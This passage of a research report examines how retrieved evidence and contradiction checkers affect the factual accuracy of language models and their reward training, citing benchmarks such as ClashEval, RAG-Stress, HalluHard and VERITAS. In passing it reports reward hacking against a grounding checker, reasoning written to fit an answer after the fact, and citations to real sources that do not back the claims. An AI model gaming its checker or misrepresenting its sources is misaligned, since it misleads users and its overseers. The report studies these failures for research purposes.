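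GPT-4o mini scores 74.0% on LLM-AggreFact, below the 77.6% of the Qwen3-32B checker in Binary RAR, so we can't assume the two have the same recall. The reply is therefore convincing about false alarms but weaker about missed contradictions. Missing some contradictions to avoid false alarms may be reasonable in training if the misses are random, because they would mostly slow learning. It is riskier if the checker regularly misses one kind of mistake, such as a wrong detail deep in a long answer, since training can then reward that mistake thousands of times.

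Developers can test the checker before relying on the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often it wrongly passes and wrongly fails the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training. For a contradiction penalty, the most useful answers to sample are probably those that passed, because any missed contradictions would be among them.

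## When the retrieved text is wrong, outdated or disputed

A contradiction check can make an answer worse even when it interprets the evidence correctly. It penalises claims that contradict the retrieved page, so if the page is wrong about a fact, the check penalises the true claim. Whether the model should change its answer to match the page depends on whether the model or the page is more likely to be right about that particular fact.

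### When deferring helps

Suppose that the model is right about a fact with probability p, that the document is right with probability q, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one is right, it is either the document, which happens with probability q(1 − p), or the model, which happens with probability p(1 − q). Deferring to the document helps when

q(1 − p) > p(1 − q)

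Both sides contain −pq, which cancels and leaves q > p.

If the model is right 20% of the time about a rare fact, such as the year of the chemist's medal, and pages of this kind are right 90% of the time, the probability that only the page is right is 0.72 and the probability that only the model is right is 0.02. The page is therefore right in 97% of such disagreements. For a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, the model might be right 99% of the time. If the search returns a page that wrongly names Lyon, and pages of this kind are still right 90% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.009 and 0.099, and the page is right in only 8% of such disagreements.

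Penalising contradictions with retrieved text can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. A model that always defers to the retrieved documents is exactly as accurate as they are. If the documents are right 90% of the time, a model with 60% accuracy improves to 90%, while one with 97% accuracy drops to 90%.

The percentages depend on the model and the retrieved text making errors independently, but the condition q > p does not. In practice, a model may have learned a popular myth from the same websites that the search returns, in which case its answer agrees with the retrieved text and the check misses the error.

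Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 1,000 questions with and without ten Google results for each question. Exactly one of the two answers was right for 19.2% of the questions. In these cases, the answer from memory was right 47.4% of the time and the answer with retrieval 52.6%. Retrieval therefore raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point. The table compares Claude with a much smaller model.

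| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: memory only (%) | With search results (%) | Mistral-Nemo 12B: memory only (%) | With search results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.1 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 |
| TriviaQA | 82.0 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 50.4 | 58.0 | 34.3 | 49.0 |
| PopQA (often obscure subjects) | 29.8 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 32.6 |
| All | 54.5 | 55.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

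The search results made Claude worse on the two general sets and better on the specialised and obscure ones. They helped the smaller model far more, raising its overall score by 8.1 points. The experiment used no checker, but a model reading search results has to make the same choice about which information to rely on.

### How often models give up a correct answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this choice in *ClashEval* by altering documents. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts, for example by making a number ten times too large or replacing a name with a slightly different one or a joke. The table shows what six models did when either their memory or the document was right, but not both.

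| Model | Gave up a correct answer for a false document (%) | Accepted a correct document over a wrong memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus accepted correct documents about as often as GPT-4o but accepted false ones only half as often. So a model can resist false documents without becoming much harder to correct.

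The models were more likely to reject larger errors. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original document gave 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. This offers some protection against absurd pages, but a plausible wrong dose is probably more dangerous because a reader is less likely to notice it.

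Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its answer, the chance fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the answers given with and without the document. They ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers of the same kind and kept the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% in cases where at least one of the document and the model's own answer was right. It followed false documents about two thirds less often, but rejected correct ones about four times as often. Context-aware decoding instead strengthens the document's influence whether or not the document is right.

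Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a similar test on 15 newer systems. They edited one statement in each passage to support a wrong answer, then counted how often a model adopted that answer after getting the question right without documents. One instruction allowed the model to use its own knowledge when it conflicted with the documents. A stricter one made the documents the main source of truth, even when they seemed mistaken. These are averages for questions from TriviaQA:

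| Systems | Misled when own knowledge is allowed (%) | Misled when documents come first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| All seven commercial-service models | 9.8 | 21.9 |
| Four small open models | 24.5 | 37.0 |
| Four models trained to search | 37.6 | 48.0 |

The lower figures suggest that the newer commercial models are harder to mislead, but they don't measure progress directly because the questions and edits differ from those in *ClashEval*. Even these models gave up about one correct answer in five under the strict instruction, the kind a developer might write to prevent hallucination. In a closer test of two 8-billion-parameter models, that instruction raised the share of correct answers given up by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, with no clear gain in how often the models used correct documents to fix wrong answers.

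False documents most often misled the models trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Such training may lead a model to rely on whatever it retrieves, though Zhou and colleagues caution that the groups of models also differ in other ways.

### Outdated and disputed pages

Altered documents are convenient for experiments but may not resemble typical search results. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected real Google results for 458 questions, many chosen because their sources were likely to disagree. Expert annotators attributed the conflict to outdated information in 62 cases, differing opinions or research findings in 115, and misinformation in only five. In another 115, the sources gave different but compatible answers, and the remaining 161 had no conflict. The choice of questions affects these proportions, but they suggest an ordinary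 search returns old or disputed pages more often than plainly false ones.

An outdated page was usually right when it was written. Asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) recounts this example from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a European Broadcasting Union study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers. A checker that compared Copilot's answer with the 2006 article would probably have found the answer supported, and might have rejected an up-to-date one.

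Dating the retrieved pages and preferring newer ones would help in a case like this, but a newer edition is not always the right reference. The cardiology audit classed some objections as version mismatches because the model had followed a different edition of a real guideline.

A model's memory can be out of date too. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) identifies cases in which a model has learned the newer fact but still gives the older one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is less likely to change a model's answer about changing or disputed facts than about stable ones, even though retrieval should be most useful for facts that change.

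The deference condition doesn't fit disputed questions because it assumes that exactly one side is right. One of Cattan and colleagues' questions is whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Some retrieved pages recommend it and others advise against it, so either answer contradicts a page. An all-or-nothing contradiction penalty could penalise both answers, but it would not penalise one that avoids the question.

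### False claims circulating online

The web may not yet contain a correction of a very recent falsehood. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test of this in August 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, and again once it was online. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

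Some models gave better answers with the new evidence. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had described a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, but identified it as fake after publication. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

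Most of these errors involved misidentified pictures and videos, but one involved fake news articles. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the fake articles as evidence. That claim would have passed a check against those articles.

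Full Fact doesn't report the total number of answers, so readers can't convert the 39 errors into an error rate. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and reported that its consumer site debunked the same claims. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and to questions that linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A year earlier, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found that leading chatbots gave false answers about such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% twelve months before. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the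 chatbots gained web access, according to The Decoder. People plant some of the false stories that chatbots find online, and Euronews (2025) describes several assistants repeating one as fact.

### Weighing and comparing sources

One remedy is to favour pages from reliable sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the average precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The test was small, and its documents had labels identifying the less credible sources, which pages on the open web often lack.

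Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights by comparing sources with one another:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system answers a set of test questions from each source separately and takes a weighted vote on each question.
3. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, not counting questions it can't answer. Its new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
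4. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

If one of four sources has a reliability of 0.9 and the others have 0.4, the first gets a weight of 2.6 and the others get 0.6 each, or 1.8 together. The reliable source can therefore outvote the other three. Hwang and colleagues report that, in experiments with simulated sources, their method beat the alternatives when reliability varied between sources. The method's weakness is that its first vote counts every source equally. If most sources have copied the same mistakes, one that disagrees with them looks unreliable and loses influence.

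Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people and places, so the models could not rely on memory to choose between them. The models generally preferred information from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. A fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

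Adding more documents can also reduce the influence of a bad one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, the rate at which GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. But the extra text also made correct documents less effective. When Claude Opus's own answer was wrong, it used the correct document 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

### Setting memory against the evidence

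Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, treats the model's memory as one more source. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then groups this passage and the retrieved ones by whether they agree, labels each with its source and discards irrelevant material. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable one, based on what the sources are, how many agree and how thorough they are.

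When asked who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, a model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. One retrieved document also had Levi in the role, but four had Jason Lee. The model corrected its mistake by giving Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Astute RAG reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval. When exactly one of memory and retrieval was right, it chose the correct one about 80% of the time, while always choosing memory or always choosing retrieval would have been right about half the time. These better choices account for roughly five of the six points gained. In a test where none of the supplied documents was helpful, Astute RAG came close to the model's accuracy without retrieval, while ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

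The gain was smaller for Mistral-Nemo, from 48.3% to 51.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model with strong reasoning. It also can't help if the model's memory and most of the pages share the same error.

### Showing the disagreement to the reader

When the sources disagree for good reasons, the system can report the disagreement instead of choosing a side. Cattan and colleagues specified how an answer should handle each type of conflict. It should give the newest figure when some information is outdated, and present the main positions neutrally when there is a real dispute. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash presented the positions neutrally for only 36.2% of disputed questions. When it failed, it typically gave only one side or heavily favoured one. The share rose to 73.3% when the model had to name the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9%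 when the researchers supplied the correct type.

Checking whether the search results supported each claim would have missed most of this problem, because an answer can present only one side of a dispute and still have every claim supported. Across all the questions, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences in the model's ordinary answers, but only 68.3% of the answers handled the conflict properly.

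Naming the conflict first slightly lowered the share of suitable answers on questions where the sources agreed, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Some of the poor answers hedged or listed several possibilities when one clear answer would have been better. Models also identified the type of conflict correctly only 53% to 65% of the time, so a system that relies on this step will sometimes report a dispute where there is none.

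### When a wrong page enters training

A bad page retrieved at answer time harms one answer but doesn't change the model, and the next user may get a better page. If the page is used in training, it can affect every later answer about the same fact, including answers written without a search.

Suppose a stored page wrongly dates the chemist's medal to 1962, and the model writes eight answers about her. Six give the correct year, 1964, and two leave the medal out. Under Binary RAR, the six correct answers score 0 and the other two score 1. GRPO then gives each correct answer an advantage of −0.58 and each answer without the medal +1.73. Training therefore teaches the model to drop a true claim, and if one of the eight had given the false year, training would have reinforced that too. Binary RAR retrieves its pages in advance, so it checks answers against the same wrong page each time the question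 comes up.

A few unrelated errors in the retrieved pages will probably do little damage when the model is trained on thousands of questions. Errors are more dangerous when many pages share them or are all out of date, because the pages then repeatedly push the model in the same direction. The damage may be partly reversible, since a model trained with Binary RAR seems to withhold facts without losing them. But users who don't know that a fact has been left out have no reason to ask for it.

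The checker might detect that a page is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out that a judge model has to reconcile its own beliefs with the reference. A checker that relies on its own knowledge over the page could accept a true claim when the page is wrong, but it could also accept a false claim when the page is right. The condition q > p also applies to the checker, with p now being its chance of being right.

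As training makes the model more accurate, a larger share of the penalties also falls on true claims. Suppose the pages are right about 95% of the facts they cover. If 60% of the model's claims are true, the page is right in 93% of the disagreements where one side is right. Once 98% of the claims are true, that share falls to 28%, and most of the remaining penalties fall on true claims. Developers could limit this by searching again when a confident model keeps making a claim that the evidence contradicts, since the page is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

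## When the retrieved text is right but the model ignores it

An accurate page improves an answer only if the model uses it. A model can have the right passage in front of it, or cite it by name, and still write something the passage doesn't support. Suppose a retrieved page correctly dates the chemist's medal to 1964 and gives no other details about her. The model can ignore the page in four ways:

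- **Its memory overrides the page.** It writes 1962, the year it learned in training.
- **It adds a detail.** It gives the right year but adds that a king presented the medal.
- **It cites the page for something else.** It states that she played the cello and links to the page about the medal.
- **It is right without using the page.** It writes 1964 because it already knew the year, and would have done so whatever the page said.

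The model does no harm here by answering correctly without the retrieved text, but it might also ignore text that could correct it. Context-aware decoding is meant to stop the model's memory from overriding the retrieved text, but it doesn't check citations.

### Reading the cited source in full

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, a benchmark, to test whether citations back the claims attached to them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A second model reads each conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so the tested model gives three answers. Its instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

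For law, research and medicine, the judging works in four steps:

1. A model extracts claims from the answer, along with their citations.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, opening web pages and PDFs. SAFE, by contrast, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays.
3. A program keeps the most relevant parts of the text, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5 mini decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

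A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. The rates therefore measure whether the cited source supports the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts against the model. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single invented one fails the whole answer.

| Model | Average (%) | Research (%) | Medicine (%) | Law (%) | Programming (%) |
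|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 |

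Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest of any configuration. It helped most in research and medicine, where a model without search has to cite papers and guidelines from memory. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law, and so did Claude's in programming.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better, since GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in every field. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

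### Real sources that don't back the claim

The results for research questions separate the two tests. The last column below is the overall hallucination rate minus the rate of wrong references. This is the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

| Model | Wrong or invented reference (%) | Content not supported (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
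| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| With search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| With search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references from both models' answers, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misrepresent a real source hardly changed. Search probably gave some claims a real reference in place of an invented one without making them any better supported. That could make the answer more misleading, because a reader who checks only that the paper exists will find it.

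Part of the problem is that the models had not always read what they cited. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may have described a paper's experiments in detail after seeing only the abstract. GPT cited more research papers than Claude, which cited more encyclopedia pages, and this may explain much of the difference between them. HalluHard therefore doesn't show how often a model contradicts text it has read.

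Models also seem to guess more when they have some knowledge of a source. In a separate test of 350 short questions, they declined to answer more often when asked about invented papers and artworks than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves traces in the training data, and that these traces prompt the model to guess.

Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. In law, reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting, but the rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude's rate stayed near 45% at every setting.

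### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. SAFE, an older method, agreed with the students on 81.8% of content, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge was therefore closer to the students than SAFE was on content, though ten answers from one field are a small sample.

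Agreement of 87.9% leaves room for a sizeable error in the rates. Claude's measured rate of unsupported content with search is 29.5%, but the true rate could be as low as about 17% if every disagreement were a false alarm, or as high as about 42% if every one were a missed failure. It is probably nearer the middle, because a judge usually makes both kinds of mistake.

The benchmark also doesn't measure coverage. The judge checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one. Fan and colleagues argue that this reduces the advantage of saying less, but a model that made only safe claims would still score well.

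### Much lower rates on easier questions

Developers often report far lower error rates. Fan and colleagues cite the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's August 2025 report of the model's test results. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate was as low as about 1% without web browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate without search was 71.8%.

The two figures can both be right. LongFact's questions are about topics that many websites cover, and a claim can pass if the search finds support anywhere. HalluHard's questions are about details of particular papers, cases and guidelines, and the model has to name the source. Short questions are also easier with search. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the limit for a test in which about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong.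 A low error rate on questions like these is weak evidence that a model's citations support its text.

Legal research tools search collections of cases and statutes before they answer, but according to Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, legal AI tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. Voss doesn't specify whether this range counts false statements, unsupported ones or both, so it isn't directly comparable with the 33.0% for Claude with search. The main academic study of such tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, which also supplied 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions.

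### Whether the answer depends on the passage

An answer can agree with a passage without coming from it. One way to check whether the model used the passage is to change the passage and ask again. Zhou and colleagues did this in the RAG-Stress test by planting false answers in otherwise accurate passages. For one question, the right answer was *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. The model kept *Tomb Raider* when allowed to use its own knowledge, but switched to *Uncharted* when instructed to prioritise the documents.

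The results suggest that many answers depend little on the passage. Even when instructed to prioritise the documents, the commercial models replaced a correct answer with the planted one only about a fifth of the time. They may have processed the passage, detected the conflict and rejected it, so the low rate doesn't prove that they ignored it. Still, a correct answer beside a correct source is weak evidence that the model used the source, because these models would often have given the same answer without it.

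Zhou and colleagues also gave the models the original, accurate passages. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, averaged over three versions of each passage, with the answer near the beginning in one, the middle in another and the end in the third.

| Systems | Correct when own knowledge is allowed (%) | Correct when documents come first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial-service models | 90.3 | 90.2 |
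| Four small open models | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Four models trained to search | 83.3 | 83.2 |

The small models gave a wrong answer about a fifth of the time even though the passage contained the right one. A program scored each answer by comparing it with the expected one, so some of these failures may be correct answers in different words. In other cases, the model probably misread or ignored the text.

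The stricter instruction, which made every group easier to mislead with false passages, did not help them use accurate ones.

The position of the answer also mattered. When documents came first, the 15 systems adopted the planted answer 37.0% of the time if it was near the end of the passage, 31.4% if it was near the beginning and 30.3% if it was in the middle. The three positions ranked the same way on two other sets of questions. A fact in the middle of a long passage may therefore influence the answer less than the same fact at the end.

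### Rewarding reasoning that uses the evidence

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't directly train it to use what it retrieves. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined models trained this way to run their own searches. Such a model alternates between writing down its thoughts and retrieving passages until it gives an answer. Search-R1, one of the best known, answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but a judge model found its thoughts consistent with the passages it had just received only 56.4% of the time. The judge marked thoughts as inconsistent if they ignored the passages, contradicted them or added unsupported claims.

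A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored slightly higher on answers (43.6%) and much lower on using the evidence (23.6%). It often moved straight to its next query without discussing what it had found. In one case, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then gave the correct answer, "Wilhelm Röntgen", with no reasoning in between to connect it to a source.

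Xu and colleagues developed a training method called VERITAS to correct this. Its reward is

correct answer + 0.05 × grounded thoughts + 0.02 × answer found in thoughts

The first part is 1 if the answer exactly matches the expected one. For the second, a checker reads each set of passages and the thoughts that follow it. The checker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 24,000 labels written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. The third part tests whether the answer's words appear in the final thoughts. The second and third parts have small weights so that a correct answer counts far more than well-grounded reasoning, and raising either weight above 0.05 made the answers worse.

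The table shows averages over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Thoughts grounded in passages (%) | Answer found in thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| VERITAS, grounded thoughts only | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| VERITAS, all parts | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Rewarding grounded thoughts raised that score by 8.9 points and accuracy by 1.6. The accuracy gain is small but appears stable, since three further runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The grounding gain is less certain, because the checker that supplied the reward also scored the results, so the model may partly have learned what that checker scores highly. The score in the last column is better evidence because it relies on a simple text comparison that the checker can't influence, and it rose by 6.1 points even when the reward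 didn't include it.

On Natural Questions, the share of grounded thoughts rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but on 2Wiki, whose questions require facts from several articles, it rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

The timing of the rewards also affected accuracy. VERITAS rewards only correct answers for the first pass through the training data, then phases in the other parts of the reward over half a pass. When Xu and colleagues rewarded grounded thoughts from the start, grounding reached 76.6% but accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 44.7% for the delayed version. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the checker but does worse at the task.

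That description may be too strong. The 43.3% accuracy is still no worse than Search-R1's 43.1%, and on 2Wiki the early reward gave much better grounding (59.5%) with slightly better accuracy. For a user who needs to trace the reasoning to its sources, losing 1.4 points of accuracy to gain 6.9 points of grounding could be reasonable.

Another limit of any method that scores written thoughts is that the thoughts may not show how the model reached its answer. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the stated reasoning was a plausible explanation made up to fit the answer. A model could summarise the passage well but still answer from memory that Röntgen won the prize.

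### A penalty based on signals inside the model

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, base their reward on the model's internal activity instead of its text. In their opening example, the evidence gives only the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, 1889. The model answers correctly, then adds how long construction took and how many iron parts and rivets the tower needed. A reward for matching the expected answer hardly penalises these unsupported additions.

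Their system divides the work between three versions of the same model. One clarifies the question, another selects passages and a third writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

α × overlap with the expected answer − λ × hallucination risk

The numbers α and λ set how much each part counts. The system calculates the risk from the language model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Each head produces a list of numbers at every word, and the system averages the overall size of that list across the answer. Jia and colleagues kept the heads whose averages best distinguished true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with both kinds of answer. They then trained a small neural network to turn these averages into a risk between 0 and 1.

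The network behind this reward learned from true and false answers, not from examples of faithful and unfaithful use of a passage. So despite its name, the reward doesn't measure how much the model uses the evidence. Even on TruthfulQA it is a rough guide. Given one true and one false answer, it would assign the higher risk to the false one about 76% of the time.

Even so, it seems to help. The table shows the share of RAGTruth answers that contained at least one claim the supplied evidence did not support.

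| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51.3 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Training for answer overlap alone (MMOA-RAG) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 31.0 |
| Training with the risk penalty | 21.2 | 24.7 | 27.7 |

Training for overlap alone removed a large share of the unsupported answers, perhaps because it favours answers that give the expected fact and then stop. With the risk penalty, the share fell a further 3 to 11 points. MMOA-RAG is a separate system, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Counting the claims per answer would help show whether the models followed the evidence more closely or only wrote less.

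The main attraction is avoiding the expense of calling a large judge model for every training answer. But a signal learned from true and false answers could miss additions like those in the Eiffel Tower example, where the extra details are broadly true but the retrieved text doesn't support them.

### What a contradiction penalty catches

Penalising contradictions deals with only part of this problem. The table compares it with a stricter check that requires the cited page to support each claim. The comparison assumes both checkers read the page correctly.

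| What the model does | Contradiction penalty | Support required from the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 1962 when the page gives 1964 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Adds that a king presented the medal | Misses it | Catches it |
| Cites the page for her cello playing | Misses it | Catches it |
| Writes 1964 from memory | Misses it | Misses it |

The penalty catches a false citation only if the cited page contradicts the claim. In HalluHard's example about SimpleQA, the cited work stated the opposite of what the model attributed to it, so a contradiction check would have caught the error. HalluHard's published rates don't separate such cases from those where the source doesn't address the claim. When Song and colleagues' annotators compared claims with search results, they found about 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one. If cited sources follow a similar pattern, a contradiction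 penalty would miss most of the unsupported content.

The checker also has to check the claim against the page the model cited. If it runs its own search, it may find another page that supports the claim and approve a citation that doesn't. That is acceptable when only the claim's truth matters, but a lawyer who repeats the citation in court needs the cited case to support the point.

A contradiction penalty may also fail to teach the model to use evidence. In Binary RAR, the checker sees the retrieved pages, while the model writes from memory and learns which claims to withhold. To learn to use retrieved passages, the model needs to see them during training, as in *TruthRL*. Even then, a reward for correct answers can't distinguish reading from remembering when the model already knows the answer. Training on questions about facts that are newer than the model, or too obscure for it to have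 learned, would make that distinction easier, because the model could rarely answer without using the passages.

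## Checks during generation compared with checks afterwards

A fair test of timing would use the same model, questions, evidence and checker, and vary only the timing of the check. Few researchers have run one. Most comparisons also change how the system searches or how it handles claims the evidence doesn't mention, and those differences can affect the results more than timing does.

### The few direct comparisons

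Ko and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of timing. One version of their system rewrote each sentence that failed the check, while the other rewrote the whole answer if any sentence failed. Both used the same verdicts and the same rewriting model. On ASQA, the two versions' accuracy scores never differed by more than 0.2 points. The choice of rewriting model had a much larger effect. For Llama 3.1 8B answering without retrieved passages, the score stayed at 23.7 when Mistral 7B did the rewriting and rose to 29.4 when GPT-4o did.

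With Mistral 7B checking and Llama 3.1 8B rewriting, correcting an answer took 3.07 seconds sentence by sentence and 5.98 seconds as a whole. Much of the difference probably comes from rewriting less text, which a system that checks afterwards could also do by rewriting only the false claims. Ko and colleagues split finished answers into sentences, so the model never continued writing from a corrected sentence. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether correcting an error early prevents later ones, which is the main argument for checking during generation.

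A comparison by Kang and colleagues seems to strongly favour checking during generation. EVER, which does this, raised the FActScore of GPT-3.5's biographies from 71.8% to 94.5%, while RARR, which edits finished answers, raised it to 74.3%. EVER was also faster, taking 142 seconds per biography against RARR's 211. The timing of the checks is unlikely to explain most of the gap in accuracy, though. FActScore counts claims that the evidence doesn't mention as errors, and RARR usually keeps these claims, whereas EVER rewrites them.

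The timing of checks probably matters more when later steps depend on earlier ones. In the chains of models in *The Hallucination Snowball*, for example, checking at every handover worked much better than checking only at the end.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite sources as they write with methods that add citations to a finished draft. Seven of the eight methods used Llama 3.1 8B. Citation correctness in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

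| Test | Expected sources cited: during writing (%) | Afterwards (%) | Citation correctness: during writing (%) | Afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37 | 75 | 21 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65 | 78 | 12 | 12 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97 | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| FEVER (single claims) | 27 | 74 | 94 | 75 |

Adding citations afterwards found more of the expected sources on every test, but citing during writing was more accurate on FEVER. Two university library experts judged samples of the answers and found every claim properly backed in 78% of those with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

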